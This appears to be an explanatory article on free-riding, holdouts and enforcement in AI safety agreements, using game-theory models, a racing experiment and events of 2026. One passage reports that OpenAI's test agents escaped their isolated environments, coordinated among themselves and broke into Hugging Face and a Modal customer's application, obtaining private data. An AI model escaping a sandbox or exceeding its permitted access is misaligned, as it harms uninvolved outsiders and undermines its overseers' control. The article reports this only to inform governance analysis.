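# Free-riding and strategic exploitation in multilateral AI safety agreements

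## What AI safety agreements are and how participants can exploit them

An AI safety agreement is a joint commitment by several companies or states to reduce the dangers of the most capable AI models. Negotiators are usually concerned about the use of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and about humans losing control of AI systems. Some agreements would be legally binding, while others are only public promises. Members may promise to test models before releasing them, report accidents, admit outside inspectors, or slow down. Each of these promises requires a member to give up money, time, secrecy or a lead over its rivals, and much of the benefit comes from the other members' restraint. A member that can hold the others to their promises while avoiding its own therefore does better than one that complies, at least until the others notice.

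### The parties and their agreements

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Governments negotiate with one another, but they also regulate and buy from their domestic developers, so their motives are mixed. Some governments run testing institutes, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce. According to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations when it announced the latest of these agreements. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can look for national security risks. Independent evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat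 Research) and Redwood Research do comparable work outside government, but they depend on the companies for access.

The loosest kind of agreement is a declaration in which governments set out common aims, as they have at the international AI summits since 2023. Companies, in turn, pledge to follow lists of practices. One such pledge is the White House Accord of September 2026, whose commitments *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. A testing accord is more demanding because several developers open their models to tests by one another or by a common outside tester.

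In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating an agreement to test each other's models. Mint, in *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, relayed reports that the agreement would be legally binding, that each company would access the other's commercial models through an API (the interface through which a customer's software uses a model), and that neither would keep the test data. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, cautioned that nobody had presented the agreement as complete and that its details might change.

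### Why safety is partly a public good

Economists call a good public if nobody can shut others out of it and one person's use leaves no less for everyone else. A stable climate is the usual example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A developer that tests a model or delays its release pays the whole cost, while everyone benefits from the lower chance of disaster. An accident at one developer can also injure people who never dealt with it, and the backlash (new laws, lost customers, general distrust) reaches careful developers too.

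Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there are five developers, and that a thorough testing programme costs the developer that runs it 10 units and gives each of the five a benefit worth 4. The programme is worthwhile for the industry as a whole, which gains 20 for a cost of 10, but the developer that pays for it gets only 4 back and so loses 6. If all five test, each receives 20, pays 10 and ends up with 10. If four test and the fifth does not, the fifth receives 16 and pays nothing. Every developer has the same incentive not to test, so if each acts only in its own interest, nobody tests and everyone ends up with zero.

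In general, with *n* parties, a cost *c* to the one that acts and a benefit *b* to each party, the free-rider problem arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*. For a party with enough at stake, its own benefit may exceed the cost (*b* > *c*), and it will then act whatever the others do. The economist Mancur Olson called parties in this position a "privileged group", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might sometimes be in it on AI safety. They add that powers acting separately may still drive one another into a race.

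A developer can keep some of the benefit of safety for itself. Customers will pay for a model that does not leak their data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible practices also help in hiring. He says recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in it. Amodei has a stake in this claim and does not say how many practices have spread this way, but the mechanism is plausible, and where it works, developers do not need an agreement to make them behave well.

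Other benefits fall in between. If the members of an agreement share their test results only among themselves, the results are what economists call a club good, meaning that one member's use takes nothing from the others but members can exclude outsiders. The agreement's designer can then offer access to the results as a reason to join. But some safety work also makes models more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the entanglement of safety and capability, so a developer that shares this work may be helping a rival catch up.

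### Five forms of exploitation, and honest refusal

Suppose four developers promise one another that an outside laboratory will examine each of their new models for six weeks before it goes on sale, and a fifth developer has not signed.

*Free-riding* is benefiting from the safety measures of others without contributing one's own share. The fifth developer free-rides when it sells its models as soon as they are ready and reassures worried customers that the industry has become much safer.

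*Holding out* means staying outside an agreement, or delaying entry, to gain from the others' restraint or to get better terms. For example, the fifth developer offers to sign if the other four cut its own testing period to two weeks.

*Stalling* is using the rules or pace of a negotiation to delay or weaken an agreement. For example, while the four were still drafting, one that had nearly finished a model asked for another working group on the meaning of "new" every time a text was ready.

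A participant *takes a side deal* when it strikes a separate bargain that changes what it gains from honouring the agreement. For example, a ministry offers one of the four a large contract if the model arrives before the six weeks are up.

*Joining without complying* means signing an agreement and then breaking it. For example, a developer might send the testing laboratory a safer version of its model than the one it sells.

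These forms of exploitation overlap. The developer with the tame model, for example, is also free-riding, but from inside the agreement. The separate names are useful because the remedies differ: incentives to join for outsiders, and inspections for members who cheat. Neither remedy does much about a participant that stalls, since it may sign and comply fully once it has had its extra months. A side deal need not involve bad intent, as the ministry may never have heard of the six weeks.

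A party that rejects an agreement because it thinks the agreement is a bad one is doing none of these things. It may believe that the laboratory's tests find nothing, or that six weeks is trivial for a rich company but ruinous for a small one. A rough way to tell such an objector from a holdout is to ask what it wants the others to do. A holdout wants the other four to keep testing, because it gains from their restraint, while an objector thinks they should change the plan or drop it. Outsiders see only the refusal, however, and a holdout will readily borrow the objector's arguments. Making the change the party asked for helps somewhat, because an objector whose complaint has been resolved should sign, while a holdout tends to find a new complaint. This is not proof, since a party can sincerely have more than one objection. A sincere objector also still benefits from whatever safety the other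 four provide, so its absence weakens the agreement as much as a holdout's does.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped their isolated test environments, shared information on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, an outside AI platform, in search of solutions. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the incident involved about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages.

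Much of the harm fell on outsiders. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI named its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but only of the events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although OpenAI's own timeline shows that an agent left a note for other agents on 12 May. In the following weeks, political pressure reached the whole industry. In a letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead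 lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, meaning deliberately slowing AI capability advances so that safety work can keep up.

The incident also shows that the choice of terms matters. The accord that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing in September would cover commercial models, but the model that drove the July break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release.

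On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, arguing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" it. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

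That premise, often shortened to "nobody can slow down alone", states the problem that every AI safety agreement has to solve. It is too strong if taken literally, since OpenAI delayed its largest kind of training runs after the July incident without waiting for anyone. But the signatories doubted that a company could hold back for a year while its rivals carried on, which is very different from a delay after a breach of its own systems.

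It is harder to judge how much the letter itself achieved. It commits no company to anything. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, valued it for creating common knowledge, meaning that each developer now knows that people at the others see the problem, and that the others know this too. Some signatories had doubts about pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Because people can sign despite such doubts, or decline to sign despite supporting pacing, signatures are not reliable evidence of motives.

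On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing the July incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside testers with continuing, employee-like access to its systems. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and in November Amodei reported that it had begun working with them.

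A company can take that step by itself, and the resulting disadvantage depends little on what others do. But a developer that observes limits on the rate of progress falls further behind as more rivals ignore them. Amodei evidently expects some developers to refuse. In a passage of the essay quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls regulation the most effective method of pacing because it also covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

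Critics objected to the plan on its merits. The New Indian Express, in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, argued that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, because satellites can count missiles but a data centre training its successor looks just like one answering users' questions. The American Conservative complained that heavy regulation would crush new companies while established ones could afford it. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) made a similar argument against Anthropic, saying that it accepts a burden and then asks governments to impose it on its competitors.

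A developer could stay out for any of these reasons without exploiting anyone. Il Foglio's argument also implies that the party proposing an agreement can have a selfish motive as easily as the party refusing it. Compelling every developer to take part stops free-riding, but an incumbent that wanted to burden its rivals would ask for the same measure.

### The tasks of a designer

Anyone designing such an agreement must first work out whether restraint can hold without an outside authority to enforce it. If it can, enough developers and states still have to join, and someone has to run the negotiation so that parties who benefit from delay cannot prolong it. The designers must then guard against side deals that could undo terms everyone has accepted. The commitments need wording that an outsider can check, and safety tests between competitors need rules on who tests what and who sees the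 results. The agreement also needs ways to detect and penalize breaches. It has to comply with competition law and leave room for newcomers, or it becomes the cartel that Il Foglio fears. Answering these questions makes it possible to judge the agreements that companies and governments made in 2026, and to separate advice that rests on evidence from advice that so far rests on theory.

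## Working out whether restraint can hold without enforcement

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to join and keep it without an outside authority compelling it to. Whether an AI safety agreement can be self-enforcing depends mostly on how much a developer would gain by breaking it while the others complied, and how much it would lose by complying while others broke it.

### One precaution, two games

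Suppose the earlier testing example, in which a precaution costs its developer 10 units and gives every developer a benefit of 4, has a sixth developer. If all six comply, each ends up with 14. If one defects by skipping the precaution while the other five comply, it gets 20. As before, a developer gets 6 more by defecting, whatever the others do, so all six defect and end up with zero.

Now suppose the precaution protects nobody unless all six adopt it, in which case each receives 24. A developer that expects the other five to comply gets 14 by complying and 0 by defecting. If it expects even one of them to defect, it loses 10 by complying and gains nothing. "All comply" and "none complies" are therefore both equilibria, meaning that no developer gains by changing its choice alone.

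| Other developers that comply | Each precaution helps by itself: comply / defect | Precaution helps only if all six adopt it: comply / defect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 / 20 | 14 / 0 |
| 4 | 10 / 16 | −10 / 0 |
| 0 | −6 / 0 | −10 / 0 |

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do. A *stag hunt* has two stable outcomes. It is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

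A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt differ in what a developer would do if it were certain that all the others would comply. In a prisoner's dilemma it would still defect, so an agreement has to change the payoffs, with penalties for defectors or benefits for members. In a stag hunt it would comply, so it mainly needs assurance that the others will too. That assurance has to be fairly strong. In the example, complying is worthwhile only if the chance that all five others comply is above 10/24, or about 42%. If the five decide independently, each has to be about 84% likely to comply, and that figure rises with every developer added.

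Accidents inside a developer's own systems are closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the stag hunt, because each developer that isolates its test environments properly removes its own share of the danger, and the others benefit whether or not they do the same. Misuse can be closer to the stag hunt. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can go to the least guarded model, so safeguards at five developers achieve little if the sixth offers an equally capable model without them. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI safety scenarios built on classic games, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt.

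These labels are only a starting point, because a small change in the payoffs can turn one game into the other. Suppose that, in the all-or-nothing version, a developer that skips the precaution while the others comply gains customers worth 15. Defecting then yields 15, compared with 14 for complying, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Public statements are weak evidence of which game the developers are in. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, cite an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh infer that each firm would like to slow down only if its rivals did, which would make the situation a stag hunt. But a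 developer in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a world in which everyone pauses, since a payoff of 14 is better than 0. The only difference is that it would keep going once the others had paused, and an executive who planned this would be unlikely to say so in public.

One can also argue about the payoffs directly, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) do in *Against racing to AGI*. They consider two powers that could race to build AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They take advocates of racing to assume a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of roughly 3 for each power if neither races, 4 for a lone racer and 0 for its rival, and 2 each if both race. They then cut the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring the total military dominance that advocates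 expect.

After these changes, a power no longer does better by racing when its rival holds back. Both choices are worth 3, so the power is indifferent between them, and any chance that the rival races still makes racing the better choice. Mutual restraint becomes firmly stable only if racing alone is worth less than 3, and nobody has measured its value.

Developers also interact repeatedly. If the six face the same choice with every new generation of models, each can threaten to stop complying as soon as another does. Let δ be the weight a developer gives the next round relative to the present one. Complying forever is worth 14/(1 − δ), while defecting brings 20 once and nothing afterwards, so complying is better if δ is above 0.3. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that repetition can in this way make the payoffs of a prisoner's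 dilemma more like those of a stag hunt. They consider the stag hunt easier to solve, since any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt.

The threat works only if the others notice the breach. If a defector gets a payoff of 20 for four rounds before they react, δ has to be at least 0.74 for restraint to hold. "None complies" is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, so repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

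### A race against the progress of safety

The six-developer example treats safety as a single yes-or-no decision, but a real race lasts for years. Early formal work also left out how a race unfolds over time. In 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which developers who want to finish first decide only once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Their model helped establish the idea that competition alone can make careful people careless. But the developers in it cannot observe their rivals and respond, so it cannot show whether restraint would last once a race is under way.

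*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety is the level of capability that researchers and institutions are ready for, and it rises by itself at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below this level. If that firm exceeds it, both firms face a risk of disaster that stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

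Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB), where α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at the proportional rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. If both advance together, profits grow by α − β for each unit of capability. The firms discount future profits at a rate r greater than α − β.

Suppose that the two firms are level with each other and exactly at the safety level. If both pace, they advance at speed g and never run any risk. Their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), so the present value of these profits, per unit of current profit, is

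P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at the full rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. A constant hazard h (the rate at which disaster strikes per unit of time) lowers the present value exactly as a higher discount rate would:

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + h).

If the hazard rises as the gap widens, h stands for what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give the same value of R. Joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when P ≥ R, and this simplifies to

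h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. Pacing is better for both when the risk of losing everything outweighs that extra growth.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which is above the cutoff of 0.5. Joint pacing is worth 0.4 and joint racing is worth 0.345. The units are arbitrary, but if one unit of time is ten years, profits grow at about 10% a year in a joint race and 5% under joint pacing, the firms discount the future at 30% a year, and the hazard during the race is about 9% a year.

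This comparison alone does not make pacing an equilibrium. The six developers in the prisoner's dilemma would also do better if all of them complied, but they defect because each chooses only its own action. Whether pacing holds depends on how a rival responds to a firm that breaks away. If each firm sees the other's speed instantly, the rival can start racing immediately, so the firm that broke away gains no lead and ends up with 0.345 instead of 0.4. The condition is then enough to sustain pacing.

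Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses growth at the rate α for each unit of capability it forgoes, rather than α − β, because the rival does not slow down and offset part of the loss.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last if both firms start level at the safety level |
|---|---|---|
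| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

In the middle region, the firms face something close to a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm with a small lead that slows down so its rival can catch up. If the rival keeps racing, slowing down is worth 0.340 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get from racing straight away. If the rival paces once it has caught up, slowing down is worth 0.370 by the same formulas. Whether the leader should slow down therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do. An agreement can help even if nobody enforces it, because it gives both firms a reason to expect pacing.

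Even so, the firms may start a pause too late. Capabilities already above the safety level stay dangerous during a pause, and the firms forgo growth while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms in the example would wait for safety to catch up only if it took no more than about 0.12 units of time, or fifteen months on the ten-year scale. If safety is further behind than that, both prefer to race, even accounting for the risk of disaster. A party that stalls for long enough can therefore make an agreement no longer worthwhile for the others.

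Faster safety research helps by lowering both cutoffs. With g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out perpetual racing. The effect is weaker if the hazard grows in proportion to the gap. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

### Why hidden capability makes restraint harder

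Real developers do not immediately see how fast their rivals are moving. They see released models, but the most capable ones may still be internal, as the model behind the July break-in was. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model with a lag, L, between a firm developing a capability and deploying it, which is when its rival first learns of it. During the lag, a firm can race while its rival still paces, building a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival cannot close this gap afterwards because both firms are then racing at the same top speed, so the firm that raced first keeps its higher profits until disaster strikes.

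In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, secret racing is not worthwhile as long as the lag is at most about 0.61 units of time, or six years on the ten-year scale. This tolerance depends on a hazard well above the lower cutoff. With a hazard of 0.6, the longest tolerable lag falls to 0.09 units, or less than eleven months, so secrecy does the most damage when the hazard is only just large enough to justify pacing. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even with full openness. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive a lag of any length.

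Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten or remove the lag by tracking internal research before release. The evaluators in the first step of Amodei's plan would then both find unsafe models and make a later promise to pace easier to keep, provided that rivals learn what they find.

The extension assumes that a model creates danger only after deployment, which is questionable because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. If models are dangerous before deployment, a firm that races in secret takes on the risk before it earns anything, so cheating is presumably somewhat less tempting than the formula implies.

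More transparency can also make restraint harder to sustain. In the July model of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops cannot start again, and that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. If the firms trust each other very little, both race until disaster. If they trust each other a great deal, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, both outcomes are possible, and faster detection can at first make matters worse. A firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop can wait for it, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. Fixing a common date for a slowdown might reduce the temptation to wait for the other firm to go first, although each would still want proof on that date that the other had slowed down.

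### What two firms and automatic safety progress leave out

The threat to resume racing punishes the cheater when there are two firms, but with six it also punishes four firms that did nothing wrong. A developer may reasonably doubt that the others would abandon a working agreement over one breach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh argue that their upper limit on how far competition pushes the technology also applies to more than two firms, but their argument requires every firm to see immediately when another stops. The argument also does not establish how many firms must take part for an agreement to be worthwhile.

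The assumption that safety advances on its own removes a large part of the free-rider problem, because neither firm pays for safety research and so neither can rely on the other to fund it. A real developer could keep to an agreed pace and still leave the testing to its competitors, as in the six-developer example.

The speed of the race may also affect the speed of safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the argument that researchers need the most advanced models to make progress on safety. If so, slowing down also lowers g, which raises both cutoffs and makes pacing harder to sustain. They reply that faster development leaves less time to study each generation of models, and that much of the necessary preparation is political and legal work that better models do little to speed up. The model can't be used to decide between these views, because it takes g as given.

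Finally, the example assumes that the two firms agree on the hazard. If one believed it was 0.9 and the other believed it was 0.3, the second would value joint racing at 0.435 and joint pacing at 0.4. It would refuse to pace because it sincerely believed the risk was lower. No assurance about its rival's behaviour would change its mind, but evidence about the risk might. The example also assumes that firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the harm to everyone else.

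### How people behaved in an experimental race

The firms in these models work out their best responses, which people may not do. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Most of the others had run out of time or failed a comprehension test. Each person played a company in a race against one competitor. In every round, safe development moved the company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

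A company that won or tied for first place could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by its group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%.

Participants chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% at 60%, and 56.4% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. They added the 10% group later, and its differences from the other two groups were only just statistically significant.

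Two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. So the low-risk pairs had no reason to hold back, while pairs at the two higher risk levels had much to gain from mutual restraint and still made the unsafe choice more than half the time. If players had to either always play safe or always play unsafe, both patterns would be stable for maximum risks between about 52% and 92%, as in a stag hunt.

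Some of the unsafe choices were probably sound tactics rather than failures of trust. A player who is unsafe once and safe from then on beats an always-safe opponent by half a step, at little risk. Always playing safe was therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three groups once players could use such strategies.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. The odds of choosing unsafe development were about twice as high after the opponent had chosen it. The claim in the paper's title has weaker support. In the fullest analysis, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development after a round in which both had played safe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han describe both findings as exploratory,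 and neither establishes a cause.

The experiment tested a race without an agreement. Players could penalize each other only by playing unsafe themselves, and a setback hurt only the company that suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The stakes were a few pounds. The players' response to an opponent's last move is still relevant to anyone designing an agreement, because the threat that sustains pacing depends on it. That response also suggests that a single breach, or a false report of one, could set off a series of breaches.

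Larger groups may behave differently. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of race with groups of two to five language models. The effect of adding competitors varied from model to model. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate its payoffs, so their choices are a poor guide to what six companies would do.

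## Getting enough developers and states to join

A state is free to stay out of a treaty, and no law obliges a company to sign a private accord. An agreement can therefore fail because too few parties join, even if every member keeps its promises. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) that getting parties to join is harder than getting members to comply. If a group can credibly threaten a punishment severe enough to stop members from leaving, the same threat will stop them from cheating, but large groups often can't make such a threat credible.

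### How large a group can hold itself together

In one version of Barrett's model, each party first decides whether to join. The members then choose together whatever gives them the highest joint payoff, and the outsiders choose separately. Members always do what they agreed, so any shortfall comes from parties that never joined.

In this example, the same six developers can each adopt a precaution that costs the adopter 10 units and gives every developer, member or not, a benefit of 4. Outsiders never adopt it. If the members do, the payoffs are as follows:

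| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 14 | no outsiders |

Two members would each lose 2 by taking the precaution, so they agree not to take it and everyone gets 0. With a third member, the precaution is worthwhile, and a group of three is stable. If one of the three left, the other two would stop taking the precaution and the leaver's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. No outsider wants to join, because it already gets 12 and would get only 6 as the fourth member. The six developers together gain 42, half of the 84 they would gain if all of them joined.

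In general, the size of the stable group is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 10/4, or 2.5, so three developers join. The model does not determine which three. But Barrett shows that if developers decide one after another, the first three refuse and the last three join, because the last three know the agreement will fail without them. A developer can therefore gain by announcing early and convincingly that it will stay out.

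One might expect a cheaper precaution to attract more members. In this model it attracts fewer.

| Cost of the precaution | Stable group | Total gain with that group | Total gain if all six join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 36 | 108 |
| 10 | 3 | 42 | 84 |
| 22 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

A member stays in the agreement because it knows the others would abandon the precaution if it left. At a cost of 22, five members would lose by continuing, so all six are needed. At a cost of 6, two members are enough to make the precaution worthwhile, so the other four can rely on them. Barrett concludes that full cooperation among many parties holds only when there is little to gain from it.

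This seems to contradict the repeated game, in which all six developers could sustain restraint by threatening to abandon the precaution forever after one breach. Barrett answers that parties who can talk to one another would not carry out that threat, because they would all do better by resuming cooperation. He considers a milder punishment, in which the offender takes the precaution for one round while the others skip it and get 4 each. With six developers, the others would get 14 each by forgiving the offender immediately, so the threat is not credible. With only three developers in the industry, they would get 2 each by forgiving, so they prefer to punish, and the largest group that can sustain restraint is again three.

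Barrett was writing about states, and he warns against carelessly applying the result elsewhere. Where the law lets companies cooperate, a court can enforce a contract between them. A contract between OpenAI and Anthropic could thus hold both to their promises, but it wouldn't bind a developer that hadn't signed. The model also treats all parties as identical, whereas one large developer may contribute more to safety than several small ones.

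Many real treaties have far more than three members. Environmental agreements have an average of 25 member countries, and more than three quarters have more than five, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Some of these agreements may require little of their members. Barrett cites Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that states comply with most treaties because the treaties avoid the kind of deep cooperation that would need enforcement. A long list of signatories to an AI declaration is therefore weak evidence that its drafters have solved the free-rider problem. But some large treaties do require a lot, and their designers relied on more than the threat to give up.

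### What an entry threshold can do

Suppose the agreement has a participation threshold of six, so it takes effect only if all six developers sign. A developer that believes the clause expects a payoff of 14 if it signs and 0 if it doesn't, so it signs.

But if one developer refuses, the other five can drop the clause and sign a new agreement among themselves. They would get 10 each instead of 0, and the holdout would get 20. A developer that expects this will refuse. It would also refuse if it expected only four others to go ahead, because it would get 16, compared with 14 for signing. Signing is better only if it expects the group to shrink to three or fewer. The effect of a threshold therefore depends on what the remaining parties would do after a refusal.

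The clause works much better for a precaution that protects nobody unless all six developers adopt it. If one refused, the other five would each lose 10 by going ahead, so everyone can believe they would stop. A high threshold therefore suits safeguards against misuse better than precautions against accidents.

A low threshold has the more modest use of protecting developers that sign early. With a threshold of three, a developer that signs is not bound by the agreement until three members have joined. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more members than their thresholds require, which suggests that these clauses mainly help parties to coordinate.

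A threshold of six also gives every developer a veto. If the others believe the clause will be enforced, each has 14 at stake, and the last developer to sign can ask for a share of it in return for signing. This is a reason to set the threshold below full membership even when the designer hopes everyone will join.

### Making membership worth more

A club benefit is an advantage that only members receive. In the example, a sixth developer gets 14 if it joins and 20 if it stays out, so it loses 6 by joining. A club benefit worth more than 6 to each member therefore makes full membership stable. A charge of more than 6 on outsiders has the same effect, because a developer's choice depends only on the difference between its payoffs inside and outside.

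A membership benefit that is too small can shrink the stable group. If membership brings an extra 5, two members get 3 each, so they will continue without a third. The third then gets 8 by leaving and only 7 by staying, so the stable group falls from three members to two.

The benefit of joining may also depend on the number of members, for example if members share their test results. Suppose each other member's results are worth 1.8 to a developer. If there are already three members, joining brings results worth 5.4, which isn't enough to persuade an outsider to join. If there are four, joining brings 7.2, which is enough. The agreement can therefore get stuck at three members, even though an agreement among all six developers would be stable. An entry threshold of five would help, because developers could promise to join without having to belong to a group too small to be worth it.

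Somebody has to pay for the benefits that attract members or bear the losses from excluding outsiders. "Large sticks may not be credible," as Barrett puts it, because members that refuse to trade with outsiders lose customers too, and they may quietly resume trading if the outsiders still refuse to join.

### How the ozone treaty attracted its members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined a threshold with benefits for members and disadvantages for outsiders. It could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, so eleven small countries could not have brought it into force. An AI safety agreement could use similar weighting, for example by taking effect only once its members together hold a set share of the world's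 advanced AI chips.

Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later rules restricted exports and some products containing the chemicals. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits. A similar exemption would be useful in an AI agreement because it would avoid penalizing a party that takes the required precautions but objects to the institution.

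The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries longer to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1990 its members agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra costs for those countries. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined.

Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free-riders, but he also explains that the treaty had an easier task than most. An industrial country gained so much more from banning the chemicals than it spent that it would have wanted to ban them even if nobody else did. These countries were what Olson called a privileged group. The trade restrictions and the fund had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members, but they did not have to persuade the largest economies to act against their own interests. Nobody has shown that a frontier developer gains from a long delay when its rivals do not delay.

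The border controls are also hard to copy. A customs officer can identify a banned refrigerant, but an AI service arrives over a network, and the customer's country cannot tell from the answers whether the developer tested the model properly. Exclusion from an AI agreement therefore has to be based on something that members can observe, such as a certificate or a shipment of chips.

Copying the outward form of the ozone treaty is not enough to get states to join and stay. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change resembled the ozone treaty in several respects, but Barrett points out that Kyoto had no mechanism to deter free-riders. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew.

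### Climate clubs and the problem of retaliation

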